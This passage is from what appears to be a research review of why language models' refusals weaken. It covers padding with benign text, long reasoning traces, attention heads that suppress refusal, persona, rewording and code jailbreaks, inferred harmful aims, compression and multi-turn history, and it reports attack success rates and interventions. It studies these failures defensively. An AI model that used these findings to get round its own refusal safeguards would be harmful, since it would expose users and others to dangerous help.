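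For both kinds of harmful prompt, *R* fell as the reasoning got longer. The fall was largest in the late layers. Before about layer 15 of 40, the refusal component was small to begin with. *R* changed much less for harmless requests, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't simply shrink all activations. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but weaker trend between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the longest range that fitted in memory.

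This is the most direct evidence for refusal dilution, but it doesn't show that the weaker signal leads to compliance. Zhao and colleagues measured *R* where the reasoning about the harmless task ends, before the model starts reasoning about the request, and *R* could recover once it does. The five shorter versions also have a gap in the middle that the full one lacks, so they differ from it in coherence as well as length.

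All the added reasoning was also harmless, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller harmful share of the context from the effect of total length. The guard-model tests did separate them. Doing so here would require a reasoning trace of the same length about the harmful request.

A given fall in *R* may also matter more in one model than in another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to the activations of several models. This generally made them refuse more, but the size of the effect varied substantially between model families.

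### Does attention explain the fall?

For each attention head, Zhao and colleagues then divided the last response token's attention to the harmful request by its attention to the harmless task in the same prompt. The average ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. They interpret this as support for refusal dilution.

Plain dilution can't produce that result within a single head. Let *A* be the sum of e^score over the request's tokens, *B* the same sum over the task's tokens, and *Z* the sum over every token in the context. The ratio is

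(*A*/*Z*) / (*B*/*Z*) = *A*/*B*

Extra reasoning makes *Z* larger, but *Z* cancels in the ratio, so the ratio can change only if the scores themselves change. The heads therefore shifted attention toward the task relative to the request as the reasoning went on, which added length alone would not cause. The shift is modest, about 17%, and the measurements stop at 4,000 tokens, far short of the 47,000 used for the refusal component.

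Attention maps for ten successful jailbreaks come closer to testing dilution. When Qwen3-14B started to write a harmful answer, most of its attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the harmful request. But a long reasoning trace will usually receive more total attention than a short request, whether or not the model refuses. Showing that this pattern matters for refusal would require comparing these maps with maps from equally long cases in which the model refused.

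In the last experiment, Zhao and colleagues selected 60 attention heads from layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Disabling six of these heads lowered the refusal component more than disabling six random heads did, and disabling heads in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than disabling later ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak undermines a specific set of safety-critical heads.

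Zhao and colleagues only removed heads, and they compared the refusal component rather than how often the model refused. Their experiment shows that the selected heads help produce the refusal component, but not that long reasoning weakens refusal through those heads. To test that, researchers would have to restore the heads' attention to the request in a long context and check whether the model refuses again. The guard-model experiment did something similar when it boosted attention to the unsafe passage.

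### Attention can fall without extra length

Attention to a harmful request can also fall when the context doesn't grow. Hu and colleagues studied jailbreaks on four chat models: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how much attention the harmful request received just before the model wrote its first word, then divided this by the attention the same request received without the jailbreak text, so a value of 1 means no change.

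The main test used 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that repeatedly revises a block of added text, fixed at 60 tokens. In Gemma, the median value across heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over 2,000 rounds of revision. It also fell clearly in the other three models.

The first number could be ordinary dilution, since 60 extra tokens will draw some weight away from a request. Dilution can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3, because the length stayed the same. In the toy formula, the revisions changed the scores but not *n*. Hu and colleagues call this effect attention slipping. It resembles the change in attention ratio that Zhao and colleagues found, although their text grew longer.

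In a second test, Hu and colleagues took three kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking, and replaced varying amounts of the added text, from none to all of it, with meaningless placeholders. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the jailbreak worked and the less attention the request received. The content of the added text therefore affects both attention and compliance, but the test doesn't show that the loss of attention causes the compliance. The text could influence refusal in other ways, for instance by changing what kind of answer seems appropriate.

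The closest thing to a causal test was an intervention that concentrated each head's attention on fewer tokens, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR). Hu and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may attend more to the harmful request and refuse it, or it may attend more to the jailbreak text and overlook what the user was asking for. Only the first would confirm that refusal had failed because the model paid too little attention to the harmful request.

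### A sudden drop at the end of reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a very different pattern. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, based on its last-layer activations. The classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, which they call the refusal score. They applied the classifier to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning trace.

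In reasoning models with weak safety training, the score rose gradually, levelled off and then collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer, a nearly fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Before the collapse, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. The safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 thinking model, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose as they finished reasoning.

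Yin and colleagues trace this "refusal cliff" to a small number of attention heads that work against refusal. They isolated each head's contribution at the point of the drop and used the classifier to see whether it pushed towards or away from refusal. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers pushed strongly away. Disabling the top 3% brought the ASR below 10%. With all heads active, two of the weaker models, small versions of DeepSeek-R1, had ASRs between 19% and 38%.

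This intervention is more direct evidence about behaviour than the one by Zhao and colleagues, because it changed what the models wrote. However, Yin and colleagues treat a low ASR as equivalent to a high refusal rate and don't analyse ambiguous answers separately. They also warn that disabling many heads can make a model's output collapse into nonsense, which also results in a low ASR. The refusal score rose when they disabled the heads, so at least part of the improvement is probably real refusal.

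The classifier may be detecting harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary chats, so it could separate them by subject alone. It would then give high scores throughout any trace that discusses a harmful subject, and the plateau would show only that the model was still processing that subject.

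Results from one model give some reason to suspect this. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in which Yin and colleagues analysed the cliff. They chose 32 prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In many cases the outcome was almost settled after the first sentence. For one harmful prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1.

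If the first sentence can settle the outcome, a refusal score that stays high until the end of the trace can't be a simple forecast of what the model will do. But the two experiments used different prompts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked cases where the trace made a large difference. Applying the classifier to those traces would show whether early scores differ between traces that lead to refusal and traces that lead to compliance.

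### Telling gradual dilution from abrupt suppression

The two accounts make different predictions, and several of them are easy to test in an open model:

| Test | Gradual dilution | Abrupt suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the refusal signal through one trace | Declines steadily | Stays level, then drops at the end |
| Compare short and long traces just before the closing tokens | Weaker signal in long traces | Similar signal in both |
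| End the reasoning early | Little or no drop | Drop occurs anyway |
| Restore attention to the request | Refusal returns | Little change |
| Disable the heads that oppose refusal | Little change | Refusal returns |

The results of Yin and colleagues favour suppression on the first test. The measurements by Zhao and colleagues are relevant to the second test and favour dilution, but they were taken at the end of an unrelated task rather than at the end of the whole trace.

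The third test gave mixed results. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often, so the suppression seems to depend partly on how much reasoning precedes it. On the last test, disabling the opposing heads provided evidence for suppression. Neither group tried restoring attention to the request. Testing both that intervention and disabling the heads on the same long traces would be most informative.

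Both accounts may be right about different situations. In the cliff experiments, the model was reasoning about the harmful request, so every new sentence could add something about the harm. In the measurements by Zhao and colleagues, it was reasoning about an unrelated task and the new text gave it no further reason to refuse, so the harmful share of the context would shrink much faster.

The cliff also can't explain why padding makes some ordinary chat models less safe. Llama-3.1-8B complied more often when harmless text surrounded a request, but it doesn't write a reasoning trace, so it has no closing tokens at which the signal could collapse. Any explanation of those results has to involve how the model reads the prompt.

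Two more recent papers suggest that the timing varies between models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how strongly a model's layers push towards refusal at each position. The push was stronger at the true start of the answer in all eight combinations of model and measure. This held whether thinking was on or off, so the increase doesn't depend on the model having written any reasoning. The increase is nearly the opposite of a cliff, although it fits the finding that safer models don't have one.

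*First Token Matters* (2026), by contrast, found suppression at the start of the reasoning trace. It measured, at successive layers, how likely a model was to begin with a word typical of refusal or agreement. As reasoning started, the deep layers favoured agreement words and suppressed refusal words, whether or not the model eventually refused. This early suppression may therefore be a normal part of beginning to reason, and it can't by itself explain why some traces end in refusal and others in harmful help.

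### Does longer reasoning weaken refusal or strengthen it?

Many researchers expected reasoning to make models safer, since a model that reasons can detect a problem it missed at first. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which using more computation to answer made models more robust to attack. They also describe deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall safety rules and reason about them in its reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained this way, refused more than the distilled models they tested. On the prompts where its trace made a difference, the outcome developed gradually over many sentences.

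A written reasoning trace can also make refusal harder to remove. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) argues that this trace, also called chain-of-thought, disrupts simple steering of refusal. This is consistent with the weaker effect that Yamaguchi and colleagues found when they removed the refusal direction from reasoning models.

Other experiments found the reverse. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave the reasoning model s1-32B 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. Both increases are well outside sampling error for 100 requests.

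However, the pilot is weak evidence for refusal dilution, because it shows that more reasoning accompanied more compliance in this model but doesn't identify the cause. The pilot used a different prompt to encourage longer reasoning, and asking for detailed step-by-step thought might encourage compliance whatever the length of the trace. The model was also presumably reasoning about the harmful request, so the extra text was not benign padding.

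Zhao and colleagues tested their jailbreak on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests at three settings of reasoning effort and found no steady effect of effort. The jailbreak succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The largest gap is four requests, well within chance. They point out that the effort setting is related to the visible length of the reasoning but distinct from it. Because every request included the jailbreak, the test also can't show whether extra effort helps the model refuse plain requests.

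Several comparisons switch thinking on or off in the same model, which keeps the model's training constant. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, did this with four Qwen3 models and scored their responses to harmful requests. All four gave harmful responses more often with thinking on:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
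| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found the same tendency under four kinds of jailbreak. On HarmBench requests, thinking raised the ASR on Qwen3-8B for all four, in one case from 13.0% to 26.0%. There were exceptions, such as one jailbreak on Qwen3-1.7B whose ASR fell from 62.5% to 55.5% with thinking. Across the nine models in the study, thinking usually made jailbreaks more successful, but some comparisons were between models with different safety training.

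Yang also reports that harmful answers followed longer reasoning. The longer reasoning may have led to compliance, but it could just as easily have resulted from it. A model that is going to help has to plan an answer, while one that is going to refuse can stop reasoning quickly.

Switching thinking on lengthens the context and also fills a space that is otherwise empty. With thinking off, Qwen3 models still receive the markers that open and close the reasoning, with nothing between them. Yan and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that attend strongly to this empty space when a request is harmful. Disabling those heads weakened the internal signs of refusal more than disabling random heads did. With thinking on, activations in the reasoning trace no longer clearly separated the requests the model would refuse from those it would answer.

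These heads suggest an explanation for the effect of thinking other than dilution or a cliff. Some of the refusal signal may depend on a particular place in the prompt template, and it could weaken once reasoning fills that place, even if the trace is short. An experiment with traces of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens would help separate this explanation from dilution, because most of the loss should appear by 50 tokens if position is the cause, but should keep growing with trace length if dilution is.

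The content of a model's reasoning trace also matters. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on mathematical solutions of similar length, some containing mental shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and others with the shortcuts removed. Training on solutions with shortcuts made all eight models more likely to answer harmful requests, while training on solutions without them made five of the eight less likely to do so. They conclude that length alone isn't the key factor. However, they varied the reasoning in the training data, not the length of the traces the models wrote when answering, so their experiment doesn't rule out a separate effect of length.

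## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and still comply?

Models sometimes miss the harm and sometimes see it and still comply. How often each happens depends on the model, the jailbreak and the amount of reasoning. In long benign contexts, some researchers have measured signs of harm and others have measured signs of refusal, but apparently nobody has measured both in the same experiment.

Failed recognition and failed refusal look the same from outside, because the model gives harmful help in both cases. In failed recognition, the model's activations never represent the request as harmful. The model may have misunderstood what the user wants, or understood it without registering the harm. In failed refusal, the activations do represent the harm, but the model complies anyway.

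The two failures need different remedies. If a model represents the harm, developers can train it to refuse whenever that representation appears, or build a monitor that detects it in the model's activations. If the representation is missing, neither approach can work. Training on examples where the harm is hard to spot might help, as might having the model reason more or checking its finished answer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads activations while a model processes the prompt. According to the paper, this detector would miss a harmful aim that becomes clear only after extended reasoning.

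### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues warned that their refusal direction might represent harm instead. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who proposed refusal dilution.) They took the harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from activations at the template tokens that follow it.

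Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. In a post about the work, the researchers report that a model may also refuse a request it judges harmless.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three types of jailbreak produced three different patterns before the model wrote anything:

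| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The model seems to recognize the harm in the persona jailbreak but comply anyway, whereas it seems to miss the harm in the code jailbreak. The rewording result is harder to explain because the refusal component was active on prompts that the model answered. A high refusal component therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, which is a problem for experiments that measure only that component.

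Chua and colleagues then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each response. Both signals returned strongly for the persona and rewording jailbreaks, and more weakly for the code jailbreak. They conclude that a model often recognizes harmful content while writing it, too late to change course. To address this, they fine-tuned models so that the two signals rise together on harmful inputs, both in the prompt and in the response. This cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67. The training also included ordinary examples of refusal, so linking the signals may not explain all of the improvement.

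Recognizing harm seems to lead to refusal more reliably in some models than in others. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) strengthened the harm-recognition signal in three models as they answered 100 ambiguous prompts. Qwen2.5-7B then interpreted 96 of the prompts as harmful, and Mistral-7B interpreted 74 that way. Each model refused more than 93% of those prompts. Llama-3.1-8B interpreted 42 as harmful but refused only about four of them, and answered the rest with harmful content and a warning.

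Wu and colleagues present recognition and refusal as independent in all three models, but their figures support this much better for Llama than for the other two, where stronger recognition usually came with refusal. Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest rise in ASR with padding in Shah and colleagues' tests. A weak link between recognition and refusal could be one reason, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

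### Is the harm still detectable in a long context?

A harmful request can leave a clear signal even in an extremely long prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

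The simplest probe, which averaged its scores across all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Another probe, which used the score of the highest-scoring short stretch of text, missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, and it raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

The averaging probe failed because of dilution. If *m* harmful tokens score *h* and the rest of an *n*-token prompt scores *b*, the average is

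*b* + (*m*/*n*)(*h* − *b*)

As *n* grows, the averaging probe's score approaches *b*, the score of a harmless prompt, but the score of the highest-scoring stretch doesn't fall in the same way. The information about harm was still in the activations, and was diluted only by the probe's averaging.

This has to be true when benign text comes after the request. A token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so the added text can't change the activations on the request itself. It can change how much of the harm signal reaches the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply. Kramár and colleagues applied their probes to the whole prompt, so their results don't show whether the signal was present where Gemini began its reply. They also didn't measure refusal.

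Models get worse at pointing out harmful text as benign text accumulates. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to list the harmful sentences in a numbered set. As the number of harmless sentences grew and the number of harmful ones stayed fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. They missed implicit harm more often than explicit harm.

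This is behavioural evidence that dilution can make harm harder to recognise, at least for small models. However, the sentences were toxic or hateful social media posts and comments, not requests for help. Listing every harmful sentence by number is also harder than noticing that a prompt contains something harmful. Even when the models picked the wrong sentences, their estimates of how much of the text was harmful stayed roughly accurate.

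Position affected recognition and refusal differently. Llama-3-8B found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning of the text, while Shah and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was safest when the request came at the end. The tasks and model versions differ, but if recognition alone determined refusal, models should usually refuse most reliably when the harmful text is where they recognize it best.

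Earlier conversation can also weaken the harm signal. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five conversations that ended in a harmful response from Llama-3-8B. They kept the final response fixed and varied how many turns came before it. As they included more turns, a classifier generally labelled fewer of the response's tokens as harmful.

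The result suggests that the model still fails to recognize the harm while it writes its answer, whereas Chua and colleagues found that the model recognized it late. The two groups studied different jailbreaks, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained their classifier only on single-turn examples, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar conversation format.

### Aims that no single passage states

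All of these tests used harmful text that was already in the prompt or response. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests a harder case, where the model has to infer the harmful aim. The study uses 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In the control condition, the full request appears somewhere in the context. In the other three conditions, the model has to work out the same aim from separate pieces by combining them, following a chain, or deducing a missing link. The context either has no added text or is padded with text from books to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Every prompt ends with the same neutral instruction.

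A judge model scored responses from 15 models on a scale of one to five. The safety ratio is the share of responses that scored below five, the score for completely fulfilling the harmful aim. A response that scored four could still contain prohibited content, so the ratio is not a refusal rate and may overstate safety. The table gives results for selected models, with the three inference conditions averaged:

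| Model | Stated aim, no added text | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no added text | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (thinking) | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 92% | 36% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
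| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 56% | 42% |

Most of the gap between stated and inferred aims appears without any long text. It averaged 44 points with no added text (95% interval 40 to 48) and 53 points at both longer lengths. Length made inferred aims more dangerous on average, but nearly all of that change came by 16,000 tokens, and Qwen3-Next-80B became safer at 64,000. The gap also appeared on HarmBench requests and in a larger run of three models on all 520 AdvBench requests.

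The control condition also tests the effect of padding on fairly recent models. At 64,000 tokens, 14 of the 15 models still had a safety ratio of at least 91% on stated requests, and only Gemini 3 Flash fell sharply. This is evidence against a large general effect of dilution, but some models may have overlooked the request rather than refused it. In a harmless version of the control, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% as the context grew to 64,000 tokens.

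The need for inference may not explain all of the 44-point gap between the stated and inferred conditions. The separate pieces could contain parts of the harmful answer, whereas a stated request left the model to supply that information itself. A model might refuse to produce harmful information but agree to summarize it from a document.

### Had the models understood the aim?

The researchers built harmless versions with the same structure to check whether models could put the pieces together. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked out the harmless aim in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. In the hardest condition at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b got every harmless case right, but its safety ratio on the harmful ones was 40%.

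This makes it unlikely that the models failed to understand what the pieces added up to, since a response that completely fulfils the harmful aim is a sign that the model combined them. But the check can't distinguish a model that recognized the aim as harmful and still complied from one that understood the aim but didn't recognize it as harmful.

Reasoning traces give more direct evidence. The researchers classified 900 responses from GPT-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, with contexts of 16,000 tokens:

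| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, the model failed to identify the harm in 78% of the unsafe cases. At medium and high effort, it failed to do so in a little over half. Missing the harm was therefore more common than recognizing it and still complying, and it was also the problem that more reasoning reduced most. The clearest examples of the second problem are the responses that gave a warning and then complied.

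The traces probably overstate how often the model fails to recognize harm at low effort. They averaged 311 characters, compared with 3,884 at high effort, so the model had little room to mention harm even if its activations represented it. Only a study of the activations could rule out that possibility.

More reasoning also helped GPT-oss-120b, whose safety ratio at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. But in the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, longer reasoning came with more compliance. This may be because their requests stated the harm outright, which left less for reasoning to uncover. When a model has to infer the aim of a request, reasoning can help it recognize harm it would otherwise miss.

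Adding an instruction to consider the harm of the combined information had an even larger effect, raising the average safety ratio from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. All three models could evidently act on the harm in many cases where they otherwise complied. The instruction may also have made them more cautious in general. Over-refusal on sensitive but harmless queries rose by 7 points for GPT-oss-20b and 11 for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

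Asking a model to classify its input can also help it recognize harm, rather than only show whether it already had. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that malicious requests were consistently easier to detect from a model's activations when the model was asked to classify its input. A model that identifies harm when asked may therefore not have represented it as clearly beforehand.

GPT-oss-120b had an average safety ratio of 86% when the pieces were next to one another and 68% when they were spread through the context. The total length and the harmful share were the same in both arrangements, so dilution can't explain the difference. Adjacent pieces may have made the harm easier to recognize. The arrangement made almost no difference for GPT-oss-20b.

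Safety training also worked less reliably when the model had to infer the user's aim. SafePATH and STAR-1, two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model, were safe on every request that stated the aim but failed on some where it had to be inferred.

### Refusal can fall when the input gets shorter

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, studied refusal without any long text. Context compression turns text into a smaller set of vectors with a learned encoder, and the model reads these vectors in place of the original tokens. Developers normally compress long documents and leave the user's question as text. Nguyen and Lin compressed the harmful request itself, so the model never received the original words.

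They tested two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC, with two models each. Refusal rates fell in all four pairings:

| Model and encoder | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, compressed | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 42.88% | 31.54% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 93.46% | 70.19% | 84.0% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.69% | 20.38% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
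| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 99.62% | 90.96% | 99.0% | 77.0% |

Most of these drops are well outside sampling error, but Mistral-7B v0.3's five-point drop on HarmBench may not be if the test used only about 200 requests, as the rounding of the figures suggests.

Length and dilution can't explain these results, because the input got shorter and still contained only the harmful request. Refusal must therefore also depend on the form in which the model receives a request. Length could still have a separate effect, since padding and compression could weaken refusal in different ways.

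Nguyen and Lin interpret the drop as failed refusal, in which the encoder preserves the meaning of a request but loses the features that trigger refusal. They trained a probe on uncompressed prompts to predict whether a model would refuse. In the two ICAE models, prompts that had scored strongly positive became negative after compression. But a failure to recognize harm would also weaken the refusal signal, and they didn't measure the harmfulness direction.

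They also don't report how accurately the encoders preserved these particular requests, so the model might have misread some of them and given confused answers instead of refusing.

Some information about harm survived compression. Nguyen and Lin trained a small classifier to estimate from the compressed vectors whether a request was unsafe, then used its estimate to control how strongly they steered the model towards refusal. At the strongest setting, the refusal rate of Mistral-7B v0.2 on AdvBench rose from 20.38% to 81.15%, while refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. The classifier could therefore detect unsafe requests, but the model may not have been using the same information.

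Restoring refusal through steering doesn't show which failure occurred either. The steering vector came from comparing ordinary prompts with versions that included an explicit cue to refuse. That cue could have restored a missing judgement of harm or triggered refusal directly.

### A test that could separate the two failures

The evidence that models miss the harm is strongest when they have to infer a harmful aim at low reasoning effort. The evidence that they recognize the harm and still comply is clearest in the persona jailbreaks and in responses that warned about the harm before providing it. It is still unclear which failure occurs when an explicit harmful request appears in long benign text. Zhao and colleagues tracked the refusal component through long reasoning, and Kramár and colleagues looked for harm in long prompts, but they studied different models and neither group measured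 both the harm and refusal signals.

An experiment could start with explicit requests that an open model refuses when they appear alone. Researchers would add benign text until the model complied with some of them, then measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and again just before the reply. They would measure the refusal component just before the reply too. The most useful comparison would be between refused and answered requests at the same length:

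- If the answered requests have a weak harmfulness signal just before the reply, the model has probably failed to recognize the harm at the point where it needed to. A strong signal at the end of the request would show that the information existed but did not carry forward.
- If the harmfulness signal is equally strong in both groups and only the refusal component is weaker in the answered requests, the failure is in refusal.

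Researchers could then restore the harmfulness signal to the level it has without padding. If the model refused again, the missing signal would be a likely cause of its compliance. Adding the refusal direction would be less informative, because it makes models refuse even harmless requests. Researchers would also have to confirm that directions derived from short prompts still work in long ones. When the model has to infer the aim of a request, they could take the same measurements after the aim first appears in its reasoning trace, without asking the model to judge it.

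## What does conversation history add beyond length?

Earlier turns can change whether a model refuses, even when the final request stays the same and the context barely grows. Past compliance often makes further compliance more likely, while a past refusal or even a harmless exchange can make it less likely. How much this effect adds to the risk in long conversations is less clear, because long conversations also give the user many attempts and few experiments separate the effect of history from that of repeated attempts.

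### A model's own answers as examples

An answer consistent with the earlier ones in the conversation history is often a likely continuation for a chat model, though the model can still give an inconsistent one. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on a similar effect, but uses invented answers instead of answers the model actually gave.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the influence of a single past answer with length held constant. The experiment gave 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is a game. Armstrong set the model's first answer to either "Yes" or "No", so the two versions of each conversation differed by exactly one token. The effect on the second answer is

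κ = ℓ(*q*₂ | Yes) − ℓ(*q*₂ | No)

where ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers yes to the second question, *q*₂. A positive κ means that the first answer pulls the second the same way.

As with refusal, most of the effect depended on a single direction in the model's activations. Holding activations at an average value along that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model. But shifting activations along that direction did not always move the second answer the same way. The shift had the opposite effect on up to 21% of questions in three base models, and on 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. A past answer can therefore strongly influence a model without making it more consistent.

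*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in much longer exchanges. It keeps the number of turns constant by always testing models at turn 100, and varies the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. Qwen3 models with thinking on did not show this effect, perhaps because they worked out each answer afresh.

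Neither experiment involved refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a study that did, in which Meincke and colleagues put scripted compliance into the conversation before an objectionable request. On GPT-5 mini, this raised the non-refusal rate from 32.7% to 65.8%.

### Refusals and harmless exchanges in the history

If past compliance can act as an example, past refusal should too. Jordan cites a study of multilingual conversations in which the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. This is weak evidence of a causal effect, because the requests a model refuses at first tend to be the most plainly harmful ones, which it would probably keep refusing anyway. Jordan also cites stronger evidence from an experiment in which adding examples of refusal to the context lowered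 the ASR.

Jordan tested nine models in August 2026 with 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution, ten times each. The final request was always the same. In some runs it came first, and in others it followed a harmless factual question or a larger version of the request that the model usually refused. The table shows how often the models complied:

| Model | Request alone | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
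|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Context dilution predicts the opposite, since the extra turn made the request a smaller part of the context. An earlier refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but significantly lowered it on five other models, even when the refused request was on an unrelated topic.

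These requests were for opinions, and the results don't carry over to requests for harmful help. Jordan also ran six of the models on requests they had sometimes refused in public tests. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version of the request, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

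*ALTSTEER* checks for a refusal signal in the model's activations just before the reply. In a small test, actually harmful requests triggered this check 93.0% of the time when they appeared alone and 89.5% of the time after a harmless exchange on a related topic. One harmless exchange therefore doesn't seem to weaken refusal much, and may strengthen it, but neither test covers a long harmless conversation.

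### The same request with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, compared harmful requests with and without the conversations that led up to them. They sent seven models a request as the last of five user messages, then sent the same request alone. They used 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. The table gives the ASR in each condition:

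| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
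| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, conversation history raised the ASR by about 32 points on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and by 12 to 15 points on GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. It made little difference to the other three models. On offensive content, the average change across the seven models was only about one point, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini were less likely to give harmful help when the history was included.

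With conversation history, the same model can therefore become less safe on one set of requests and safer on another. The two sets also used different kinds of conversation, so the type of harm may not explain the difference. Many of the offensive-content requests succeeded without history, which left less room for history to raise the ASR.

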